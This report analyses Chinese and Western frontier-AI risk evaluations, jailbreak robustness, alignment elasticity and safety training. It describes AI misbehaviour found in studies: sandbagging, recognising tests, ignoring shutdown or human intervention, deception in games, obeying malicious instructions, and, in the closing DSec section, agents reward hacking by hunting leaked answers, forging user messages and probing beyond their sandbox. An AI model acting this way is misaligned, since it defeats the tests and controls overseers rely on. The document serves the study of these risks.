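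The cyber tests also show why the 45-degree line is difficult to use. The laboratory plots each model's capability against its safety, as the law suggests, but in this test "safe" means bad at hacking. A model that gets better at security work will therefore usually lose safety points, however well its developer controls access to it. The laboratory finds that stronger models are less safe and calls this an inherent trade-off, but safety and capability could hardly rise together on such a graph unless the model refused the tasks.

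The capability score has a different problem, which is that it depends on which models are tested together. On each benchmark, the best model in the group gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between. If raw scores run from 20 to 80, a model with 50 gets 0.5. If a new model with 95 joins the group, the old model drops to 0.4 without having changed. The score works for comparing models within a group, but nobody can use it to check whether safety has kept pace with capability from one year to the next.

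### The other results of July 2025

Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight and five were proprietary. Eight came from China, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The seven areas cover three of the framework's four domains and leave out the fourth, accidents.

| Area | What the laboratory looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help with hacking; independent attacks | All green |
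| Biological and chemical risks | Dangerous knowledge, help with laboratory work, refusals | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Hiding a different aim during development | All green |
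| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because collusion depends on how many systems interact, which it thought a measure of one model's abilities could not capture. It also noted that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

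The biological and chemical results are the most worrying, and their thresholds are the easiest to defend, because the laboratory based them partly on how human experts performed. In one test, models look for the error in a laboratory procedure. Experts found it in 38.4 percent of cases and o4-mini in 45.1 percent. In another, models answer questions about why an experiment failed. Experts got 79 percent right and R1 76.9 percent. The yellow line is the average of the experts' error rates on the two tests (61.6 and 21 percent), which is 41.3 percent. A model that makes fewer errors than that is as useful as an expert for troubleshooting. o4-mini came closest to the line, with an average error rate of about 45 percent. The laboratory thought that models might already be past the line if testers tried harder to bring out their abilities.

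For dangerous biological knowledge, the yellow line is a safety score of 55 percent. This is the average of four numbers: the experts' error rate on a test of hazardous knowledge (39.5 percent), an assumed error rate of 20 percent in predicting which proteins are toxic, and refusal rates of 80 percent on two sets of harmful requests. Most models scored below the line. Applying the formula to the published scores puts only Claude 4 Sonnet and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B above it. In chemistry, where the line is 51.3 percent, only Llama passes, largely because it refuses so many requests. It turned down 92.7 percent of one set of harmful chemistry questions, whereas DeepSeek's V3 turned down 3.3 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B turned down 1.3 percent.

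However, averaging refusal and knowledge scores allows a very knowledgeable model to pass if it refuses nearly everything dangerous. Users of an open-weight model can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge, so for such models separate thresholds would be more informative than an average.

The comparison with experts is also less alarming than it sounds. All 18 models beat the experts' 60.5 percent on the test of hazardous biological knowledge, including a small Qwen model that scored 73.5 percent. But the expert figure comes from two people who worked without outside resources, and the questions are multiple choice. The laboratory also cites earlier studies in which people using AI did no better at planning biological attacks than people who only had the internet. It therefore says only that it can't rule out most models being in the yellow zone, and asks for a closer study of real threats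 before anyone draws a firmer conclusion.

To test persuasion, the laboratory recruited 8,913 people. Each rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, such as that insurers should be allowed to see customers' genetic tests, discussed it with one of ten models for more than five rounds, and then rated it again. The model posed as a helpful assistant while trying to move them towards the opposite view. Such large experiments with real people are rare in this field. The weakness of this one is that the laboratory counts a significant change of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation" whether or not the model argued honestly, so a yellow rating shows that a model is persuasive but not necessarily that it manipulates people.

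The laboratory defines uncontrolled AI research narrowly, as a model appearing to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing another. The green result therefore does not address the danger that TC260 describes in version 3.0 of the national framework, that AI could speed up the development of better AI, since a model could do this while being entirely honest.

### The edition of February 2026

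*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight are Chinese, and the selection is more representative than in 2025, with models from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance as well as Alibaba, though none from DeepSeek.

The researchers updated five of the seven areas. They added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, bringing it to 32, and tested self-replication when a model has few resources and faces repeated threats of termination. In the hacking challenges, models still failed at tasks that needed extended planning, and they seldom corrected their own mistakes. Reasoning models had become considerably more persuasive.

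Some of the new experiments concern how a model can become less safe after its developer has trained it. In one, mixing 1 to 5 percent bad data into further training was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. In another, some agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they saved experiences in memory and built their own tools, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. A model that is in the green zone at release may therefore not stay there. In a more reassuring trial, OpenClaw agents did not seem to become less safe through contact with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

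Liu and colleagues also tested countermeasures, which were a much smaller part of the first report. With a new training method, persuasion shifted models' opinions up to 62 percent less, and the models remained as capable. In cybersecurity, they had one AI system attack to find weaknesses and another repair them, which improved the repairs.

Two changes make the new edition less useful for tracking the thresholds over time. The 2025 summary table gave a risk zone for each experiment, but the new one does not. The researchers also did not update the biological and chemical tests, although most models had fallen short on these in 2025 and the laboratory had asked for further study.

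Version 1.5 is still the current edition on AI45Lab's page. The researchers justified that version partly by the pace of progress, citing an estimate by the American evaluator METR that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Even at that pace, the length will have more than doubled since February. The version's tests cover GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2, but Concordia AI was already comparing DeepSeek's model with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in November. By July 2026 several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia AI's monitoring platform. The green ratings of 2025 therefore apply only to that year's models.

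### How the approach compares with American frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these, most of them American, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with only 34 percent and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8 percent. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, did not score the Shanghai framework, but their four dimensions can serve for a rough comparison:

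| Dimension | Median of the twelve | The Shanghai approach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | Seven areas, with an E-T-C analysis of the threat |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | Numbers for some yellow lines, a description for the red line in cyber offence |
| Risk treatment | 21% | A required action for each zone, but no measure of how strong the safeguards must be |
| Risk governance | 20% | Developers decide for themselves |

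The Shanghai approach identifies risks well. American frameworks tend to focus on a few fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, while the laboratory also tests persuasion and collusion and added new risks in 2026. Its numerical yellow lines are another advantage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in this field as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and none of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or higher for defining how much risk it would accept. The companies often use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

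But a score of 0.6 on CyBench doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. For that, Stelling and colleagues want a maximum probability for a given amount of harm, for example a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. The developer would then need two kinds of indicator, one for how dangerous the model has become and one for how well the safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator has to reach one too, and if it can't, the developer pauses. The laboratory's biological and chemical scores average the two kinds of indicator together, so good results on one can make up for bad results on the other.

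The Shanghai framework is firmer about pausing. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions like stopping development, and several measure their risk against competitors, which could lower everyone's standards together. The Shanghai framework, on paper, requires suspension in the red zone, and its yellow lines don't move when a competitor releases a riskier model. The important difference is that the laboratory's thresholds mostly concern other developers' models, whereas each company writes its framework for its own.

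### Who has to act when a model crosses a line

The laboratory addresses its recommendations to developers, which it calls "frontier model providers", but it cannot order them to halt work, add safeguards or withdraw a model. If Alibaba or OpenAI disagrees with a red rating, the laboratory can only publish it. Publication lets customers avoid a model with a bad result and lets other researchers check the tests, but it helps less with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

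The laboratory develops its own series of models, InternLM, which it could suspend, but neither report includes any of them. Testing them would show what the laboratory does when it bears the consequences of a yellow or red rating itself.

American companies also make the initial decision themselves, but the law has begun to hold them to their written safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the authorities their framework. China has no comparable rule. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu signed safety commitments that include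 setting its own thresholds, and a few other Chinese companies joined later. According to AI Frontiers, none of them had fulfilled the commitments by WAIC 2025.

The laboratory's lines would most likely gain force through Zhou Bowen's other post, as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety. If the group wrote a yellow line into a national standard, the CAC could check it when a company files a model. The biological and chemical thresholds would be the obvious candidates because the calculation behind them is public and the tests are cheap to run. The group would first have to separate a model's knowledge from its refusals and get better data on experts. It would also need someone other than the developer to run the tests, since a model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

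## Measuring the risk of released models

Concordia AI has regularly tested other companies' released models since November 2025, when it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI's launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, describes it as the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

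Its main advantage is that testing is ongoing. One-off studies soon go out of date, and when ChinAI checked three safety benchmarks that Chinese organisations maintain, only CAICT's seemed to get regular updates. Developers' own reports are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests.

### From two scores to one index

The platform gives models a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, such as exploit a software flaw or correct a laboratory procedure. Safety tests measure how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so a model with high capability and low safety scores has a high index.

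The formula is in the full report, not the launch summary. The simplified index below shows how such a measure behaves by multiplying a model's capability by the share of safety points it fails to earn. The formula and the four models are invented. Only the last column follows Concordia AI's own definition, under which a model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe.

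| Model | Capability | Safety | Calculation | Index | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.10 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60 × 0.60 | 36 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 × 0.80 | 32 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 60 | 50 × 0.40 | 20 | No, because of B |

Model A is the most capable, which puts it on the frontier, but its good safeguards give it the lowest index. Concordia AI found that most models on the real frontier are reasoning models. This alone does not show that they are high-risk, because the frontier always includes the most capable model, however safe it is. Concordia AI's more worrying finding is that reasoning models are far more capable than other models but only about as safe. If a model's safety score stays at 60 while its capability rises from 40 to 60, its simplified index rises from 16 to 24.

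Concordia AI reports trends using the "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model has reached so far. This number can never fall, so it stays flat if one developer releases a very risky model and everyone else then becomes more careful. The measure makes sense for open-weight models, which remain available after better ones appear, but it is a poor guide to the typical model's risk.

### The first report, November 2025

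Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then improved in the three areas of misuse. The sharpest increases were for xAI's Grok in loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan in biology, so the differences don't simply follow whether a model is American or Chinese.

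The best scores on three cyber benchmarks show how quickly capabilities grew:

| Benchmark | What it tests | A year earlier | Late 2025 | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting weaknesses | 55.4 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| CyBench | Professional hacking challenges | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory had given a green rating for cyber offence only a few months earlier, and the CyBench result makes that rating look less reassuring. A score of 40.0 corresponds to 16 solved challenges, one short of the laboratory's yellow line, although the two organisations may have set up the test differently.

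In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and two did better at planning cloning experiments. Safeguards lagged behind these capabilities, though results varied by test. Forty percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful biology and chemistry prompts in SciKnowEval. Only 15 percent of models refused that large a share in SOSBench-Bio, and 35 percent of models refused less than 20 percent of its requests.

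Loss of control is harder to test because there is often no harmful request to refuse. Concordia AI uses honesty as one measure, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty benchmark MASK, and 30 percent scored below 50. Low honesty scores are a sensible early warning, but a model can be dishonest without being able to escape control.

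### Two trends and a sudden jump in 2026

The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May. According to Concordia AI's summary, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know what misuse looks like, so they can collect requests for malware or pathogens and train a model to refuse them. It is much harder to collect examples of an agent quietly ignoring an instruction to stop, and a filter on users' questions would not catch that behavior.

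Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at WAIC. On 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increases in the first report were 17 to 50 percent over a year. Either risk from models grew much faster in 2026, or the new version measures risk differently, or both.

A change in testing method alone could produce such a jump. Suppose a model has a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 80 when testers make harmful requests directly, which gives it a simplified index of 16. If the testers then add adaptive jailbreaks and the safety score drops to 30, the same model's index rises to 56, three and a half times as high. A drop of 50 points is realistic, judging by the DeepSeek model that Concordia AI tested in November.

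The older benchmarks also left little room for a severalfold rise. A perfect score would be only 14 percent higher than the late 2025 score on WMDP-Cyber and 9 percent higher on CyberSecEval2. Worse safeguards could have accounted for the rest of the rise, but Concordia AI had found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving. The new method therefore probably accounts for part of the increase, at least for cyberattacks.

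Testing an older model with both the old and new methods would separate the two causes. Suppose a 2025 model had an index of 20 under the old method and 40 under the new one, and a 2026 model had an index of 100 under the new one. The headline figure would rise fivefold, from 20 to 100. The change in method would account for a factor of 2 and the newer model for a factor of 2.5, and only the second factor would reflect an increase in danger.

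### PACEbench and the pace of cyber capabilities

Other sources give good evidence that models themselves changed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions built PACEbench in 2025 because they thought existing hacking tests were too easy or artificial. According to AI Safety in China, they concluded from the results that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks.

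That conclusion is now out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute dates the first successes on expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, to 2025. In 2023, models could only do the work of an apprentice with less than one year of experience. In early December 2026, the news site AIAIAI.FYI reported on its *AI safety* page that OpenAI models had passed what people describe as the hardest British cybersecurity test.

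The 2025 conclusion still fits some newer models better than others. In November 2026, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 could help a user find and exploit weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance took a much broader approach in February 2026. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, criticise earlier tests for concentrating on known hazards and reusing old datasets. Their own benchmark has 94 specific risks in 20 categories, which they call pillars, arranged in three layers:

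| Layer | Pillars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 7 | Privacy, crime, false information, physical and psychological harm, hate, sexual content, and risky behaviour by agents |
| Extended | 5 | Robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks |
| Industrial | 8 | Use in fields such as medicine, finance, law, education and government |

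The pillar on agents draws on long-standing problems in safety research, including reward hacking, harmful side effects, resistance to being interrupted, and behaving differently when unsupervised.

The researchers tested 22 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen families, and ranked 18 of them. They also used five jailbreak methods to test the models' safeguards. The Claude models did best overall, and the DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close. The Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack.

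Nearly all models did well on ordinary harmful content and in the industrial layer. They did much worse as agents, in scientific research, in controlling robots, in social situations and on catastrophic risks. Some agents became so fixed on a goal that they ignored commands from people trying to intervene. In strategy games, models deceived other players without being told to. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have spent years training models on offensive or illegal content, and that models have partly learned to avoid suspicious words instead of recognising a harmful purpose.

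This agrees with the split that Concordia AI reported three months later. The agreement is useful support because the Beijing institute used a different set of risks.

Jailbreaks changed the safety ranking considerably. Llama models had looked safe when testers asked for harmful content directly, but under attack they produced it several times as often, and sometimes orders of magnitude more often. Claude models sometimes became even safer under attack. Many models also readily gave out specialised knowledge that they should have withheld when harmful requests looked like academic questions.

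The researchers see evidence of a trade-off between performance and safety in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that the company optimised for long chains of reasoning. It was less safe than the ordinary version on multiple measures. But in the researchers' fundamental tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced harmful content much less often than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. So models can become more capable without becoming less safe, although DeepSeek's specialised training seems to have reduced safety.

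The results for each pillar deserve more attention than the overall ranking, which doesn't show how far apart the models are. With so many pillars, a poor result on one of them can also have little effect on a model's overall rank. If all 20 pillars counted equally, a model that came first on 19 of them and last of 18 models on catastrophic risks would have an average rank of 1.85 and would probably rank first overall.

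### American tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department also evaluates Chinese models, but Remler (2026) counts only three published assessments and considers all of them late. In *Red Lines*, a June report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he says the department should publish its findings within 72 hours of a model's release.

Remler, who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. His report covers models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He finds that these models can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and that each new one follows the Communist Party's ideology more closely. He also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than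 those built on American models.

This last figure and the Beijing institute's result, which placed DeepSeek next to GPT, seem to conflict but can both be correct. Much of the difference comes from what they tested. The American figure concerns agents that obey harmful instructions, while most of the Beijing institute's pillars concern other things, including many on which nearly every model does well. The models also differed, since the Commerce Department's 2025 comparison used DeepSeek models older than V3.2.

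The finding that Chinese agents follow malicious instructions 12 times as often as American agents is also hard to interpret without a base rate. The Chinese rate would be 12 percent if the American rate were 1 percent, but 60 percent if it were 5 percent, which would make the Chinese agents unusable for anything important.

In other cases, the evaluators disagree about what counts as a risk. A chatbot that denies there is any democratisation in Taiwan gives a safe answer under China's standard for generative AI. Remler considers the same answer evidence of a risk, because users abroad adopt the party's ideology along with the software. Better testing could not settle this disagreement, since both sides agree on what the chatbot does.

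Assessments also differ in whether they judge a model's risk against other models or in absolute terms. Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's capabilities less dangerous than those of the leading proprietary and open-weight models. Remler argues that policy should not be based on such comparisons. He says a model that can help attack a power grid is dangerous even if an American model would do it better, and calling a model "behind" can make governments complacent. He is right, though his figure of 12 times is itself a comparison with American models. Concordia AI also assessed the DeepSeek model in absolute terms, finding that it does better than human experts on selected biological benchmarks and may make it easier for people without much knowledge to troubleshoot laboratory work.

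The Beijing institute and Concordia AI test for self-replication, biological misuse and resistance to shutdown, which American researchers also look for. Remler's claim that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" therefore goes too far, though it describes much of the compulsory testing. The two organisations' published results cover Chinese models that the Commerce Department has not assessed publicly, so they could also fill some of the gap that Remler complains about.

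### How much a refusal is worth

Other Western testers judge safeguards by how hard they are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The American company Gray Swan instead publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

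Both numbers are small enough that the models would do well on a scale that rewards refusing more than 80 percent of requests, but attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt were independent, they would have about an even chance of success after 50 attempts on the first model and after 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but the example shows how a model can refuse most requests and still be easy to jailbreak. Concordia AI's early results report how many models refuse most requests, not how well those models withstand repeated attempts.

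### Full marks, alert models and hidden weights

Once the best model scores 91.7 out of 100 on a benchmark, the benchmark can barely measure further progress, and an index that relies on it will level off while the danger keeps growing. Test questions can also end up in training data, which lets a model answer from memory. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. Concordia AI checked for such contamination in its DeepSeek assessment and read the logs for signs that the model had found the answers in unintended ways. Replacing old tests with harder ones leaves room to measure progress but prevents comparison with earlier years, which is a problem with version 2.0 of the platform.

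Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 recognised tests most notably on benchmarks for harmful agent behaviour and resistance to shutdown. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the international scientific assessment published that February, lists this ability among the findings that undermine testing.

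Tests of behaviour can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or it may treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and rewrite a shutdown script that it would leave alone in real use. Tests of knowledge are less affected, because a model that answers difficult questions about viruses must have the knowledge, whatever it thinks the questions are for, although it could still hide what it knows by answering badly on purpose. The results on loss of control, where Concordia AI saw no progress in early 2026, are therefore the most open to doubt.

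An index adds a problem of its own, because somebody has to decide how much each test counts. Take two invented models:

- Model X scores 90 on a test of hacking knowledge and 20 on practical challenges.
- Model Y scores 70 on knowledge and 36 on practical challenges.

If the tests count equally, X is more capable, with 55 points to Y's 53. If practical challenges count three times as much as knowledge, Y leads by 44.5 to 37.5. The second weighting seems better for predicting real attacks, but reasonable people could choose either, and a reader who sees only the final index can't tell that the order depends on the weighting. Concordia AI's launch summary is more useful here than its headline numbers because it also gives results for individual benchmarks. For example, a reader worried about biological weapons can see how many models refuse the relevant requests.

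## Alignment research at Chinese laboratories and universities

When a test reveals that a model deceives people or resists being shut down, researchers still have to find out why and train it to behave differently. In China, most of this work takes place at universities, and much of the rest at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and companies that train their own models.

### How much research there is

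By Concordia AI's count, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety nearly quadrupled between spring 2024 and April 2026, to 57, and the number of main research groups rose from 11 to 28. EconoTimes reported about 36 papers in June 2025, which suggests steady growth. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

The counting rules affect these numbers. For the 2024 report, Concordia AI included only papers on large models or on AI for scientific research, which left out many relevant studies of smaller models. A main group needs a senior researcher with at least three qualifying papers, so the number of groups rises almost automatically when everyone publishes more. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because this rule set a much higher standard than the earlier list had.

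Most of the 11 groups were at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The list also included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft's research centre in Beijing and a team at ByteDance whose relevant researchers worked in the United States, so it is not always clear what counts as Chinese research.

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Some groups worked on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Others tried to improve Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic in which a model learns from written principles. Others studied whether values a model learns in one language carry over to other languages. There was much less work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

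### Why alignment can wear off

Any developer can spend months making a model safe and then have somebody else undo much of that work with a little extra training. In one of the best-known results, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University propose that this happens because of *elasticity*, an aligned model's tendency, when trained further, to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

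Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing data:

1. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A word with a probability of one half needs one bit to encode, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten. A model that predicts a text well can therefore store it in less space, so training for better prediction is also training for better compression.
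2. The model first learns to compress a huge pre-training dataset, then a far smaller alignment dataset, for instance of polite and harmless answers. Its capacity is limited, so it has to compromise between the two.
3. Further training adds a third dataset and forces a new compromise. Losing a little compression on every word of the huge dataset would cost a great deal in total. Losing a lot on every word of the small one costs much less.
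4. The model therefore gives up alignment first. Ji and colleagues derive that the change in how well it compresses each dataset is inversely related to the dataset's size.

With *N* for the size of a dataset and *Δ* for the change in its compression rate, adjusted so that the two datasets are comparable, the result is roughly

*Δ*(alignment) / *Δ*(pre-training) ≈ *N*(pre-training) / *N*(alignment).

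If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further training that makes the model 10 percent worse at compressing the alignment data makes it only 0.01 percent worse on the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further than the stiffer one. The amount of data corresponds to the stiffness of the spring.

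The argument applies even if the extra data is harmless, so a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its own products could weaken the safety training by accident.

The experiments test two predictions. The first is that a model should return to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward. Ji and colleagues trained Llama models in steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to behave like later ones, and vice versa. Training error was lower when going back.

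The other prediction is that an aligned model should rebound towards its pre-trained behaviour. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on a smaller number of bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster. The decline slowed once they were close to their pre-trained behaviour, as expected if models tend to return to it.

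| What the researchers varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion | Larger models deteriorated faster at first, then levelled off |
| Amount of pre-training data | TinyLlama after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens | More pre-training had the same effect |

If this trend continues, alignment will become more fragile as models grow. But the largest model in the size comparison has only 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest amount of data tested is only one and a half times the smallest. Leading models are far larger than any of these, so applying the trend to them means extrapolating well beyond the sizes tested.

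The theory also depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed over the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main weakness. Cost kept them from tracking elasticity through all of pre-training and alignment. They also leave open how much data a model needs before the effect appears.

Ordinary forgetting is a possible explanation, since neural networks often lose what they learned last, but it fits the rebound experiments less well because it does not predict that more alignment training leads to a faster fall. The experiments show the effect more convincingly than they show that compression causes it.

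In 2025 the paper won a best paper award at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Later work supports its practical message. In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that 1 to 5 percent of bad data can make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed dangerous biological material from pre-training data, and their models withstood far more hostile retraining than models that had only learned to refuse. Elasticity predicts this result, because retraining cannot return a model to knowledge it never had.

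In June 2025 OpenAI researchers showed that a small dataset can also push a model back towards good behaviour. They used a few hundred harmless examples to restore a model that bad training had made broadly harmful. Pre-training text contains both helpful and malicious writing, and elasticity alone does not predict which kind of behaviour a model will return to.

### Training safety and ability together

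The Shanghai AI Laboratory took a more optimistic approach in July 2025 with SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model for text and images that it presents as an application of its AI-45° Law. Instead of adding safety at the end, the laboratory trained safety and general ability together. It began with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model, and continued in four stages:

1. **Worked examples.** The model learns to reason in long written steps.
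2. **Reinforcement learning with several aims.** The model tries many answers and receives rewards for good ones, first mainly for general ability and then also for safety and values.
3. **Shorter reasoning.** The laboratory rewards efficiency, partly because a long chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to write something unsafe.
4. **Careful searching.** The model learns to consult outside sources and to judge how confident it should be.

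The rewards come from *verifiers*, separate systems that score answers. A safety verifier detects harmful content in text and images, and a value verifier scores how well an answer agrees with accepted moral and social norms. A knowledge verifier checks whether the answer is correct and penalizes correct guesses made with low confidence. This penalty is a good idea because a model that learns to guess in mathematics may also guess about medicine.

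The laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 scored 46.54 percent higher on average than the original Qwen model on safety benchmarks, without losing general ability. It also outscored GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on those benchmarks. The laboratory repeated the training with three other base models, including one from DeepSeek, and got similar improvements, so the method is not specific to Qwen.

The gain of 46.54 percent is relative. A model would improve by about that much if its share of safe answers rose from 60 to 88 percent. That would be a large improvement, but 12 percent of its answers would still be unsafe, which is a lot for a public service.

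The cause of the gain is also unclear, because SafeWork-R1 is a reasoning model and the original Qwen model was not. Learning to reason before answering may by itself make a model safer, since reasoning can help it detect when an innocent question comes with a suspicious picture. The best comparison would be with a copy of the Qwen model trained through the same four stages without the safety and value verifiers.

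The comparison with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 is even less informative. The laboratory chose the benchmarks and knew during training which kinds of safety it wanted to improve. These benchmarks mostly consist of harmful requests in text and images. They are a poor test of whether an agent that works for hours will decide to ignore an instruction, which is where many models now do worst.

Elasticity is another reason to doubt that SafeWork-R1's safety is built in. The model keeps its base model's pre-training, so Ji and colleagues would expect further training to pull it back towards the base model's behaviour. A developer could test this by training SafeWork-R1 and an ordinary aligned model on the same bad data and comparing how fast each deteriorates. If SafeWork-R1 deteriorated much more slowly, that would be better evidence of built-in safety than a higher benchmark score.

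### Agents that cheat while they learn

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model reward hacking. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at DeepSeek. Most of the report covers the engineering of DSec, which provides the sandboxes in which DeepSeek's agents practise. A single unit of the system provides about 3 million sandboxes a day. The few pages on agents that cheat are unusually frank for a Chinese company.

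Training an agent involves a loop. The agent works on a task, such as repairing a program. A checker then runs tests and gives a reward if the program passes, and the training software adjusts the model to do more of whatever led to rewards. If the agent passed because it found an existing copy of the answer, the adjustment makes it more likely to look for answers next time.

DeepSeek's agents searched files and logs for leftover answers, tried to forge messages from the user, and tried to replace a basic system program to get around checks. Outside the sandbox, they scanned for reachable servers and downloaded newer versions of the software they were supposed to write. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files, apparently to read a protected file. The command corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

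Huang and colleagues describe four countermeasures:

- **Clean environments.** DeepSeek has agents build many of the practice tasks. The builders use separate accounts from the agents that later train on the tasks, and DeepSeek removes leftover data first.
- **Limits on files and messages.** Agents cannot read the logs or use the internal channels, even when they have full administrator rights inside the sandbox.
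- **Limits on the network.** Each task has a list of services that the agent may reach, and the system blocks everything else.
- **Closer observation.** DeepSeek looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and tightens the system as models improve.

An invented example shows why even a few leaks matter. An agent tries a task 1,000 times. It solves the task honestly 100 times and finds a leaked answer 50 times, so a third of its rewards come from cheating. If new controls block 40 of the 50 leaks, only 10 of 110 rewards, or 9 percent, come from cheating. But if the task is too hard for the agent to solve honestly, the same 10 leaks account for every reward. Cheating therefore has the most influence on the hardest tasks, which developers need most to improve a model.

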